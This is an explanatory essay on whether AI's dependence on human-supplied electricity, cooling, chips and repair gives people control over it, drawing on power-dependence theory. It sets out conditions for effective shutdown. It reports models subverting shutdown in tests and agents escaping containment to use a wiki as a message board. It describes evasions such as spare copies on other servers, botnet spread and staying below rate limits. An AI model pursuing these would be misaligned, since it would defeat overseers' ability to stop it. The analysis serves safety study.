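# AI's Dependence on Human-Supplied Power and Infrastructure as a Safety Assumption

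## What an AI system runs on and who supplies it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs, and the most capable run in large buildings full of specialised chips. Those chips need electricity, cooling, network connections, repair and funding, all of which people currently provide. Many arguments that humans can keep AI under control rest on that fact, often without stating it. The reasoning is that if a system began to do serious harm, its operator (the company, person or agency that runs it) could stop it, and failing that, someone else could cut off something it needs.

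How far we can rely on this assumption depends partly on what an AI system consumes, who supplies those resources, and how long the machines keep running when a supplier stops. The easiest way to see these dependencies is to follow a single request.

### Weights and chips

Suppose a tenant pastes a rental contract into a chatbot and asks whether the notice period is legal. The text goes over the internet to a data centre, a warehouse-like building that houses computers called servers and equipment for storage, power and cooling. There, a large language model uses the text to produce an answer one word fragment at a time.

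The model is mostly a large file of numbers called weights. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic produce the weights through training, in which they run a vast amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjust the numbers until its output is good. Running the finished model to answer the tenant is a separate and far smaller job, though the same data centre may do both.

The file is portable. NVIDIA, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, lists the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 as having a trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights and run them, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on machines they own or rent. In either case, whoever has a copy can keep it indefinitely, and cutting the power to a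 data centre stops the model from running there without erasing the file.

The hardware is much harder to get. To run at a useful speed, the weights have to sit in the fast memory of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. One of NVIDIA's current Rubin GPUs has 288 gigabytes of this memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least four of them, and more in practice because the same memory also holds the tenant's contract and the work in progress. NVIDIA sells these GPUs in racks of 72. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip-industry conference, counts more than 80 partner companies involved in producing the racks, with over 350 factory sites in 30 countries.

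Chips and the machine time they provide are called compute, which developers often rent. The research group Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the large data centre Colossus 1 and Anthropic, a competitor, as its user. A question sent to Anthropic's model may therefore be processed on SpaceXAI's machines, and either company could refuse to serve it.

The tenant might also ask the system to look up the landlord's registered address, draft a letter and send it. A system that does this is an AI agent, one that takes actions over many steps with little human input. After each step, the result goes back to the model, which then produces the next step. According to NVIDIA, such systems consume up to 15 times as many word fragments as older AI applications. An agent that works on a task for a day needs uninterrupted supplies for that whole time, whereas a chatbot needs them for a few seconds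 at a time.

### Electricity

NVIDIA lists the power consumption of its DGX B300, a server with eight GPUs, as 14.5 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware in November. That is enough to power about 70,000 DGX B300 servers. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI infers its numbers from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Cooling and other overheads add perhaps a fifth to the computing load at peak for a site like this.

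A utility supplies most of this power, over a grid that a separate organisation may keep in balance. In northern Virginia, where data centres are densely clustered, the utility is Dominion Energy and the grid operator is PJM. At 7:56 am on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure there took a high-voltage line out of service. The line's protection worked correctly, but according to PJM, data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts disconnected from the grid without warning and switched to their own backup supplies. It was the largest event of its kind that PJM had seen.

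Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), written by an engineer who designs such systems, describes what happens inside the building at a moment like that. A switch operates within a fraction of one AC cycle, batteries take over, the generators get a signal to start, and the computers carry on without dropping a transaction. In this case the grid suddenly lost demand several times the size of San Diego's, but most people using the computers probably noticed nothing.

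The batteries (an "uninterruptible power supply", or UPS) only have to supply power until the generators are running. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026) gives common runtimes of one to two minutes for the very largest commercial sites, five minutes for cloud and shared facilities, and 10 to 15 minutes for sites with financial customers. Those figures come from a 2020 source, but *Right-Sizing UPS Runtime for the Modern Data Center* (Agee) finds a similar spread in published practice, from roughly one minute to thirty. The industry's standards let the designer choose the runtime.

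Sites that mainly train AI models often have no backup batteries for their computers. Meier and colleagues explain that training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the partly trained model, and that developers have judged that batteries would cost more than the work they would save is worth. A power cut stops such a site immediately. The developer loses the work done since the last checkpoint and can resume from that checkpoint once power returns.

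Once generators take over, the limit is fuel. The trade magazine Mission Critical reported some years ago that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, had set a minimum of 12 hours of fuel on site. Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* puts the upper end at 96 hours. That figure probably does not apply to the biggest AI sites, because a diesel generator burns about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, and four days of fuel for New Carlisle would come to about 30 million litres. A site can run for longer with regular deliveries, which makes fuel dealers suppliers too. Most data-centre operators rely on such deliveries, according to Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026), and by April conflict in the Middle East had raised the price they pay for diesel in the United States by up to 40%.

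### Cooling

Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. According to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, the company's newest racks remove this heat with a mixture of water and glycol that flows through plates sitting directly on the processors. Equipment makers provide the pumps and heat exchangers, and the site's owner keeps them running.

Liquid-cooled processors have very little time before they overheat if the coolant stops flowing. *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers* (Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia, 2017) describes an experiment in which the coolant pumps on a rack of working servers were switched off. Processors at full load began to throttle, cutting their own speed to avoid overheating, after 23 seconds with warm coolant and 34 seconds with cold. Idle processors took five to six minutes. The hottest processors in the experiment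 were rated at 160 watts, and a current AI chip can give off around ten times as much heat. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* warns that a high-power chip can reach its thermal limit in less than a second, and then shuts down to protect itself. Vertiv sells data centre equipment and has a reason to stress the danger, but ten times the heat should make the time much shorter than 23 seconds.

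This affects the battery figures above, because five minutes of battery power for the servers helps much less if the cooling pumps have none. Vertiv adds that most liquid-cooled installations have no dedicated backup power for cooling. According to the engineering firm Cundall's *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, pumps can switch to battery power in a power cut if any is available, but chillers restart only on generator power, and the water in a dense site warms up within seconds.

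### Network, payment and repair

Telecommunications companies carry the tenant's question to the data centre and the answer back. If they cut the connection, everyone outside the building loses the service at once, but the computers inside still have power. A training run with its chips and data on one site could continue, and so could an agent as long as its task needed nothing from outside. The cut would also hinder the operator, whose staff normally manage these machines remotely. The DGX B300 has a separate network port for this, and without a connection to it, someone would have to walk up to the server and press the power button.

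Money flows through the same chain in the other direction. The tenant pays the developer a subscription, the developer pays the owner of the machines, and the owner pays the utility. A missed payment doesn't cut off service until a person, or a billing program someone set up, suspends the account. The contract determines when that happens. A prepaid balance can run out in the middle of a task, while a large customer who pays by invoice will usually get reminders first.

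A lack of repairs takes even longer to have an effect, because manufacturers build in spares. The DGX B300 has twelve power supply units and needs six. NVIDIA nevertheless tells owners to replace a failed unit immediately, and its *Safety* guidance restricts servicing to technically qualified people. Newer designs make this work easier. ServeTheHome reports that technicians can swap trays without cables in the Vera Rubin rack, and that health checks that used to take a machine offline for hours now run while it works. But people are still needed, even after some ordinary power disturbances. Power Magazine describes protection schemes that count dips in the grid voltage, move the site to backup after the third dip within a minute, and keep it there until a person reconnects it by hand.

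AI workloads also strain the equipment around the chips. When thousands of GPUs start and stop together, a site's power demand swings within seconds. For *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, Malik (2026) spoke to more than three dozen power specialists and heard of cracked turbines and of batteries that needed replacing within months or even weeks. One person involved in financing data centres said that some were running only about 80% of the time. That is a single anonymous estimate, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that these sites run themselves.

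### How soon the machines stop

This table repeats the times given above for electricity and cooling. The times for the other rows depend on contracts, stocks of parts and luck, so no single number fits them.

| What someone withholds | Who supplies it | How soon computing stops |
|---|---|---|
| Grid electricity | Utility and grid operator; fuel dealers for the generators | At once without batteries; after about 1–30 minutes on batteries alone; after about 12–96 hours on stored diesel |
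| Cooling | Site owner, equipment makers | From under a second to about half a minute for busy chips |
| Network access | Telecommunications companies | Service to outside users ends at once; work inside the building can continue |
| Payment | Users, developers, investors | When the unpaid supplier suspends the account |
| Spare parts and repair | Equipment makers, technicians | Gradually, as parts fail and nobody replaces them |
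| New chips | NVIDIA, other designers and their manufacturers | Not until the existing chips wear out; only growth stops |

People who control the building can use the fast methods. An outsider such as a utility, a fuel dealer or a chip maker has to wait hours, days or years for its actions to take effect, unless the site lacks backup.

Developers and their suppliers set up this arrangement for ordinary business reasons, not to keep AI in check, and they keep changing it for the same kind of reasons. Developers gather chips in huge buildings because training needs many of them to work in step, and they buy power from the grid when the grid can deliver it. Engineers install batteries so that customers do not lose work. NVIDIA raised the coolant temperature in its racks to save energy, which lets many sites do without a chiller. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* points out that a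 builder can finish a data centre in under a year, while new power generation for it could take a decade. Some developers therefore supply their own power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that at least three of the seven American sites in OpenAI's Stargate programme will use on-site gas plants to avoid the queue for a grid connection. Each of these choices affects what an outsider could withhold, or how soon withholding it would have an effect. The dependence follows from how companies deploy AI today, so it can weaken without anyone deciding to remove a safeguard.

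## When dependence gives control and when it does not

An AI data centre needs a utility, a fuel dealer and a repair crew, but that does not mean any of them could stop the AI running inside it. Sociologists faced a similar problem in explaining why some people can make others do things they would rather not do. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) gave an answer that later researchers extended from individuals to organisations, and with a few additions it also applies to AI systems.

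### What dependence is

Emerson's starting point is that power belongs to a relationship. To call someone powerful is empty until we say over whom, because the same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another. What gives A power over B is B's dependence on A:

$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}$$

Here $P_{AB}$ is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and $D_{BA}$ is how much B depends on A. This dependence rises with B's stake in what A supplies and falls as B gains access to the same thing elsewhere. Emerson also counts what B must give up to use the alternatives, so a source that B can barely manage to use does little to reduce its dependence on A. The paper describes these relations as direct and inverse proportion but leaves the exact formula to experiment, so the equation shows whether power rises or falls but gives no unit for measuring it.

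Suppose a company runs an AI agent on rented machines. If only one firm has suitable chips to rent, that firm could demand almost anything. If a dozen firms have them, the company can move its agent by the end of the week, so its current supplier can demand only what the company would accept to avoid the cost and trouble of moving.

Nobody has to intend such a shift. Emerson imagines two children who are each other's only playmate, until a third moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. The child with two playmates now needs the first one less and will slowly dominate their games, even if none of the three understands why. In the same way, a new firm that rents out chips weakens existing firms' hold over their customers.

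Emerson also lists four ways the weaker party can reduce the imbalance. It can care less about what the stronger party supplies, or find other sources. It can make the stronger party want more from it, as AI systems do when people come to rely on them. Or it can form a coalition so that the stronger party can't get what it wants elsewhere.

### Six conditions for leverage

Emerson defines power as a potential that exists whether or not anyone uses it. For AI safety, we need to know whether a supplier could use that power. Leverage here means the ability to stop or change what a system does by withholding something it depends on.

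Emerson's two variables supply the first two conditions for leverage: the system has to need the input, and it must lack another source. The next three come from asking what the supplier has to do. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, break control into a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and withholding a supply takes all three. The last condition is that the cut has to achieve its purpose. Together they are:

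1. Need: the system cannot carry on without the input.
2. No substitute: it cannot get the input, or something that does the same job, from another source in time.
3. Reach: the supplier can withhold the input from every copy of the system.
4. Timely knowledge: the supplier learns of the harm early enough for the cut to work.
5. Will: the supplier is prepared to make the cut, and free to do so.
6. Harm that ends with the supply: once the system stops, the damage stops too.

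Withholding an input gives no control over a system that can do without it, as when a telecommunications company disconnects a data centre in the middle of a self-contained training run. An input's cost is a poor guide to whether the system needs it. In *Resource Dependence Theory*, a review of research that applied Emerson's ideas to organisations, Nienhüser (2008) explains that a resource can make up a tiny part of an organisation's costs and still be critical if the organisation would cease to function without it. Coolant pumps, for example, are a small part of a data centre's costs, but it cannot run without them. New chips are very expensive, but the existing ones keep running if new ones are withheld.

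A supplier loses leverage when its customer has a substitute. After data centres in northern Virginia switched to backup power in July 2026, for example, their utility could not have stopped them by cutting the power while their fuel lasted, even though they still needed electricity.

Dependence gives less control over open-weight models because a supplier may not be able to cut off every copy. The developer of Kimi K2.5 can shut down its own service within minutes, but not the copies that other people have downloaded. If a supplier can stop nine copies out of ten, whether that helps depends on what the tenth can do alone.

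Whoever cuts the power must learn of the harm early enough to make the decision and for the cut to take effect. If a site has 96 hours of diesel, a utility that plans to prevent harm by disconnecting the site must know about it four days ahead. The utility is also poorly placed to find out, since its meters record how much electricity the building draws, not what its computers are doing. Even an operator can find out too late. An agent might send a thousand fraudulent invoices in ten minutes at night, and the operator would hear about it from the victims the next morning.

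A supplier may also know and do nothing. Jaquette's university lecture, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, gives the example of an electric company, which every organisation needs but which cannot simply refuse to sell to one of them. A supplier that is free to refuse may still not want to lose the revenue. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people can have the technical ability to stop a system but face strong pressure to keep it running.

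Finally, some harm outlasts the system that caused it. If an agent has already published a hospital's patient records, switching it off does not make them private again. In other cases the stop itself is dangerous, as when a driverless car loses its computer in the fast lane. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, discusses a shutdown design that relies on the system's surroundings to cope safely once it stops. It notes that regulators can help meet this condition in advance, for instance with speed limits and braking standards that keep a vehicle slow enough to stop safely.

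Dependence gives people control if all six conditions hold for at least one of an AI system's many suppliers. For a model that runs only in its operator's own building, that supplier is usually the operator, who can cut the power to the servers directly, has logs of what the system does and answers to no customer for switching it off. If the operator does not know there is a problem or does not want to act, people have to rely on other suppliers, who are slower and know less.

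### Stopping and deterring

So far, withholding has meant cutting power to the machines so that the program stops running. A supplier could also threaten to withhold something and hope that the threat alone changes what the system does. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling makes this distinction for warfare, separating brute force, which takes or blocks something directly, from coercion, which works through the other side's wish to avoid being hurt. Force works "against weeds or floods as well as against armies", but coercion needs someone with something to lose. Schelling remarks that a driver who bluffs his way through a junction can't do so against an unmanned vehicle.

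Cutting the power is force in this sense, and it works whatever the system wants. A chess program and a scheming superintelligence both stop when their chips have no current. Deterrence asks much more of its target:

- The system has to value continuing, or at least act reliably as if it did.
- It has to foresee the cut and connect it with its own behaviour.
- It has to expect that the cut will not come if it complies. As Schelling writes of a victim who faces certain death, the prospect may stun him, "but it gives him no choice".

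Companies routinely retire AI models when better ones arrive. If a model expects to be retired next spring however well it behaves, a threat to shut it down then gives it little reason to comply.

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems value staying in operation at all. According to *The Law of Stop*, the technical literature predicts that they will if they pursue goals strongly enough, because staying in operation is useful for almost any goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that both the informal and the mathematical versions of this argument need substantial further assumptions and evidence. There is some evidence from experiments. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) cites a report that some leading language models occasionally subverted a shutdown mechanism in simple tests when they had not finished their tasks. But a system might do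 that only to finish its task, in which case it would resist being switched off partway through but be indifferent to a threat to switch it off afterwards. Resistance to shutdown is therefore weak evidence that deterrence would work.

A threat can also backfire. A system that foresees the cut and wants to avoid it can comply, but it can also look for other sources, which is one of Emerson's four ways to reduce an imbalance. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* describes an extreme case, in which an AI gradually moves key industry off the Earth, where humans cannot switch it off. That scenario is speculative and distant, but the same incentive could much sooner lead a system to do something simpler, such as keeping a spare copy on another company's server. Deterrence requires a system that has foresight and prefers to continue, and these qualities also give it a reason to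 undermine the conditions that stopping relies on. A plan to stop a system is therefore safest when the system has no warning, which deterrence has to give.

At present, threats to withhold supplies work more reliably on the people behind an AI system than on the system itself. A company can understand a warning from its utility and has revenue to lose. If it switches off its AI in response, the threat has worked, whether or not the AI values anything.

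### Three levels of dependence

Emerson's equation applies to a particular pair of parties. For an AI system, the other party can be its operator, any person willing to help it, or humanity as a whole. People who say that "AI depends on us" often switch between these meanings of "us".

A system depends on its operator if it stops when the operator withdraws support. Most commercial AI services depend on their operators in this way, but some systems need not. If an operator abandons an agent running on a rented server with a prepaid balance, the server's owner has no reason to stop it until the money runs out. Such an agent is operator-independent, though it still needs other people's work.

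The next level is dependence on some willing human. The abandoned agent needs a firm that will sell it machine time, but any firm will do. Refusal would stop it only if all the firms that could serve it refused together. Emerson calls such a coalition a "collective actor", and it has leverage only while its members act as one, so a single firm that agrees to serve the agent can undo it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses game theory to study what people can expect from a much more capable AI, and similarly ties leverage to control over things the AI cannot get elsewhere.

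A system can lose even this dependence for a while and still need humanity as a whole. For example, no one is choosing to supply a computer that runs off a solar panel in a forgotten shed, so no one could stop it by refusing. But people made the panel and the chips, and when a part fails, only human industry can provide another. No group of AI systems and robots can replace that industry today. A group that could, and that could also maintain itself and grow even if every human were gone, would be a self-sufficient AI population. According to Mohseni, such a population would result from AI that can do all the work humans do and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing without people.

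These levels of dependence can fail only in one order. A system that could survive without any people would not need a willing supplier, and a system that needs no willing supplier does not need its operator. The reverse is not true, as the examples of the agent and the shed show. Evidence that AI cannot yet survive without people is therefore not evidence that any particular person can stop a given system.

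The order also affects how easily people can use the leverage. An operator can act on one person's decision. A boycott by suppliers requires competitors to agree, probably across borders. At the last level, people could in principle stop the solar-powered computer by no longer making spare parts for anyone, but this would take years to work and do far more damage to themselves.

### How leverage differs from other kinds of safety

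Leverage is easy to confuse with alignment, containment and corrigibility, which might also keep an AI system safe. Suppose an agent that manages a warehouse has begun to order dangerous chemicals. An aligned agent, whose goals match those of the people it affects, would not have placed the orders, or would cancel them once it understood the danger. Containment would limit what the agent can do, for example by giving it no access to the ordering system. A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown whether or not it could resist, so it would stop when the manager told it to. If all three fail but the agent still needs the server in the back office, the manager has leverage over it.

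Containment and leverage are the most similar of the four, since both work from outside the system, but containment restricts what gets out and leverage restricts what goes in. Either can exist without the other. A well-contained model might have its own generator, and a model that depends completely on one data centre might have unrestricted internet access.

Mohseni's model separates leverage from alignment mathematically. The AI's degree of independence, $\theta$, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep if people no longer did their part. It ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing without people, to 1, where it loses nothing. Alignment, $\alpha$, is the weight that the AI's choices give to human welfare. The AI's preferences in the model summarize what it reliably does, and Mohseni makes no claim about what goes on inside it.

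Now set $\alpha$ to zero, so that the AI gives people resources only as payment for what they supply. If it produces $\kappa$ with all the resources and full human support, it would produce $\theta\kappa$ alone. If it hands people a share $x$ of the resources, large enough to sustain their work, it produces $(1-x)\kappa$. The deal is worth it for the AI only if

$$(1-x)\kappa > \theta\kappa, \quad \text{that is,} \quad x < 1-\theta.$$

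An AI that would keep 90% of its productivity without people will therefore never give them more than a tenth of the resources, and a fully independent one will give them nothing. The AI's capability, $\kappa$, cancels out, so a very powerful AI that still needs people is in the same position as a weak one. This result leaves out any damage people could do to the AI in a conflict, which Mohseni treats as a separate source of leverage. The model is also very simple and treats all of humanity as one party. But it makes Emerson's equation concrete by showing that the limit on what people can get from an AI that does not care about them falls steadily as the AI needs them less.

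### The clover and the bee

The idea that machines will stay under control because they need people is older than computers. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country that has destroyed its machines and reads the treatise that persuaded it to. The treatise argues that machines are evolving and may come to rule over people. To the objection that machines cannot reproduce because people have to build them, it replies that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system, and that the bee is part of that system.

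Butler's example is about reproduction, but it also counts against the idea that dependence means control. The clover needs pollination and, according to Butler, has no other pollinator. It is therefore strongly dependent on the bee by Emerson's definition, yet the bee does not control it. The bee comes for nectar, knows nothing about seeds, and could not coordinate with other bees to withhold pollination even if it did. The example meets the conditions of need and no substitute, but not those of knowledge and will.

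The obvious reply is that people, unlike bees, can find out what their work supports and agree to stop. This reply is good for an operator who watches the system every day, but weaker for a fuel dealer who is paid to fill the tanks at a data centre and has no idea which models the generators will power. People may still have leverage over machines, but Butler's argument shows that "we control them" does not follow from "they need us". Anyone who wants to draw that conclusion has to show that the suppliers in question are in a better position than the bee.

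### Europe and Russian gas

Unlike Butler's clover, which never finds another pollinator, the European Union found other sources of gas. Because it publishes its imports, we can follow how a supplier's leverage shrinks. In 2021 Russia was by far the largest supplier, and the EU could not replace it quickly because that would take new pipelines and terminals for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which arrives by ship. Russia was also able and willing to withhold gas. In the first half of 2022, the year it invaded Ukraine, it made what the European Commission calls "unilateral supply cuts".

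The EU responded with two of Emerson's four methods. First, it reduced its need for gas. Governments agreed that August to coordinated cuts in consumption, and demand fell by over 19% between 2021 and 2024. Second, it bought gas from other suppliers, as these figures from the Council of the EU's *Where does the EU's gas come from?* show.

| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Imports from Russia (billion cubic metres) | over 150 | 36 |
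| Imports from the United States | 18.9 | 75.6 |
| Imports from Norway | 79.5 | 89.3 |
| Russia's share of pipeline gas | about 40% | about 6% |

Russian deliveries fell by about three quarters. Extra gas from the United States and Norway replaced a little more than half of the loss, and lower demand and other suppliers covered the rest. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, puts Russia's pipeline share higher, at 48% in early 2021 and 15% in the third quarter of 2025 (The Sofia Globe, *Eurostat*, 2025), but the share fell steeply in both series.

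Import volumes are an imperfect measure of leverage. They depended on European policy as well as on Russian supply, and they do not show what Russia could still have made a government do. Russia evidently kept some leverage. In 2025, when it still supplied around 12% of the EU's imported gas, including LNG, a European Commission staff paper warned that these purchases left the EU open to "potential coercive actions". The EU has since decided to ban all Russian gas by the end of 2027.

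Even so, Russia's leverage depended heavily on timing. It was strongest in the first months, before the substitutes arrived, and Russia's own cuts gave Europe a reason to secure them quickly. A supplier that uses its leverage without achieving its aim at once may have less of it the next time. A company that cuts off an AI system but leaves a copy running elsewhere could lose leverage in the same way, if whoever runs the copy then looks for a more secure source of power or chips.

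Europe escaped its dependence on one gas supplier by relying more on others. LNG rose from 22% of its gas supply in 2021 to 41% in 2025, and more than half of that LNG came from the United States, according to think-tank figures reported by Agence Europe. Imports still made up 89% of supply. Similarly, an AI system that moves from one cloud company to another is free of its old operator but relies on human industry as much as before. Europe could turn to Norway and the United States because they were already exporting gas. An AI population that wanted to do without people altogether would have no existing alternative supplier, and would first have to build the industry that now keeps it running.

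## "We can always switch it off"

In May 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said in a BBC radio talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", that a thinking machine might turn out to be cleverer than people. He allowed that people might still keep such machines in their place, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but he did not promise that this would work. His point was that even if it did, our species would feel humbled. In another talk from about that time, he said we should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

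Turing's passing remark has become a standard answer to worries about AI, the idea that we can pull the plug if it misbehaves. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), explained in the journal *Science* why that might not help. A machine can finish its task before people understand what it is doing, so their objections come too late. Wiener compared this to driving a car, which may hit a wall before the driver can see it and brake, even if the brakes work. Turing's "strategic moments" raise the same difficulty, because someone has to recognise them when they come.

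### The argument written out

The slogan leaves out most of its premises. For an AI system that has begun to do harm, the six conditions for leverage supply them:

1. Need: the system cannot run without electricity and working chips.
2. No substitute: it cannot get these from another source in time.
3. Reach: someone can cut them off for every copy of the system.
4. Timely knowledge: that person learns of the harm early enough.
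5. Will: that person is prepared to act, and free to.
6. Harm that ends with the supply: once the system stops, so does the damage.

Therefore, people can end the harm by switching the system off.

If all six premises are true, the conclusion follows. But "always" implies that they are true of any AI system at any time. A single counterexample refutes that claim without showing how many systems the argument does cover.

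Nobody seriously disputes that AI needs electricity and chips. Sienicki and Sienicki, whose October 2026 analysis looks for ways AI could contribute to human extinction, grant that disconnecting a model on known infrastructure is a practical and effective safeguard in many settings. Whether the other premises hold depends on where the system runs, who is watching it and what it has already done.

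### From one building to many computers

For software, the second and third premises are hard to separate, because a copy running elsewhere is itself a substitute. An operator might cut all power to a site in Virginia while the same agent keeps running in Ohio.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider what authorities could do in such an emergency. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt the development of advanced AI. The first step is to find the hardware, for instance by tracing the system's internet address. If the system has reached only a few data centres that are easy to locate, they consider shutting it down "relatively technically straightforward".

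In the pessimistic case, a system has many copies on personal computers or on a botnet, a network of machines taken over without their owners' knowledge. Tracking down every copy could be effectively impossible. Barnett and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could shut down such a system, and they can only suggest drastic measures for further research, such as turning off parts of the electrical grid.

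The researchers' ratings of more routine controls show the same divide. They see no technological hurdles to inspecting data centres or restricting what AI developers do there. Controls on consumer computers get their lowest rating, which means that not even working prototypes exist. These ratings are the researchers' own preliminary estimates, but they fit what we know about the hardware, since a few hundred large buildings are much easier to watch than many millions of private computers.

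Barnett and colleagues also propose ways to slow a runaway system's spread. Cloud companies, online financial services and freelance-work sites could check their customers' identities more strictly, so that the system would struggle to rent machines, move money or hire people. These checks target the middle level of dependence, where the system needs some willing human. They are meant to stop suppliers from serving the system by mistake, but they do nothing about a supplier who knowingly sells to it.

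In another paper, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use the term "Off Switch" for something that does not exist yet. They mean the technical, legal and institutional means to halt all dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, possibly for decades. Their list of open questions is a useful corrective to the idea that the switch is already on the wall:

- If a US president wanted to halt AI development tomorrow, would that be possible, and under which legal powers?
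- Who should have the authority to order a halt, and how could others stop them from abusing it?
- How far could AI models spread before an Off Switch became infeasible?

Barnett and Scher also suggest that a developer should not release a model's weights if the world could no longer implement an Off Switch once the model had spread. The gaps they list show that "we" cannot currently switch off AI in general, because no person or institution is in a position to do so. They do not show that an operator would struggle to stop one faulty agent in one building, which is a much smaller task.

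### Knowing what to switch off

Wiener's driver can see the wall, but an operator has to notice the harm, identify the system causing it, decide what to do and then do it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that these steps need not come one after the other, since an automatic limit can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the cause. Suppose a company's software suspends any agent that sends more than 50 emails in a minute. If an agent starts sending thousands at 3 am, the software will stop it within the minute, even if all the staff are asleep.

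This is probably the best reply to Wiener, because the limit can act as fast as the agent. But it catches only the behaviour its designer thought of. An agent that sends 40 damaging emails a minute would pass. If the company lowers the limit to 10, the new limit will start to interrupt agents doing nothing wrong, and staff may get used to overriding it. Barnett and Scher face the same trade-off on a global scale, where a false alarm could halt a whole industry and a missed danger could be fatal.

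Outsiders have an even harder time, because they depend on the operator to tell them when something goes wrong. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counts three major incidents in which AI agents escaped the restricted environments meant to contain them. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on their tasks. The incident became public only in September 2026, though Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about it many months earlier. A utility or cloud company that learned of the problem from the news could not have acted in time, no matter what it could switch off. Later that month, Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, spoke at a US Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents. He stressed in his opening remarks that policymakers need reliable information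 about what AI systems have done (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

Even people who know that something is badly wrong may not know that an AI is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise that the American research organisation RAND ran four times in 2025, with different participants each time. The participants played the senior officials who advise the US president in a security crisis. They heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that other countries were reporting similar attacks. They did not learn who was responsible until the second half, set a week later, when they were told that AI agents had acted on their own and had since spread around the world.

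Participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI had launched it, they wanted to work closely with China to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly do both, so a government might have an adequate way to stop the AI and still spend the crucial first week preparing for war with a country whose help it needs.

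Participants found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. But in all four sessions they questioned whether the United States could shut down robots, vehicles and industrial control systems on a wide scale. They wanted to know which ones they could turn off individually, and some suggested that manufacturers would have to build physical switches into the machines.

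The organisers withheld the attacker's identity, so the exercise cannot be used to estimate how long a real investigation would take. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and the others were analysts. But the difficulty they faced does not depend on their experience. Cutting off an AI system is the right response only if an AI system is causing the attack, and this may not be clear from the first reports.

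Once people know that a system should be switched off, its operator has to be willing to stop it, even though it brings in revenue and customers rely on it. If the operator refuses, a government needs the legal power to cut the electricity.

### Stopping a component and stopping a process

Suppose the operator notices the problem and switches the system off within a minute. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that this may stop only one component, either the model or the machine it runs on. The wider process can continue, because it may include other programs, other organisations, and people who have already acted on the model's output.

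Imagine that an AI agent at a software company writes a faulty update for a program that pharmacists use to check doses. The company discovers the fault and switches off the agent. By then, thousands of pharmacies have installed the update automatically, another firm has copied the code into its own product, and pharmacists are relying on the program's results. Switching off the agent prevents it from writing more faulty updates, but the harm from this one continues. To end it, the company has to withdraw the update, warn the other firm and contact the pharmacies.

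In this example one part was clearly at fault. Sienicki and Sienicki draw on systems engineering to add that harm can also come from interactions between parts that each work as intended. Two trading programs that respond to each other's prices could drive a market down even if neither has a bug. An operator looking for a broken component would not find one, and might have to stop both programs, which may belong to different companies.

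Backups can make a shutdown safer or less effective, depending on what they duplicate. If the pharmacies keep an independent way to check doses, they can do without the program for a day, so the company can shut it down without endangering patients. But a backup copy of the faulty agent keeps the hazard going. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend a plan that settles in advance what to stop, who may order it, how connected systems will respond and which services must continue.

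The analysis is conceptual. It lists six factors that affect whether people can intervene, including how easily they can locate the harmful process and whether they have the authority to act, but it doesn't measure any of them, so we can't use it to estimate how often switching off a system would fail to end the harm. It does show that the last premise can fail in ordinary deployments, even when the AI doesn't copy itself or resist anyone.

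### When a system has already spread

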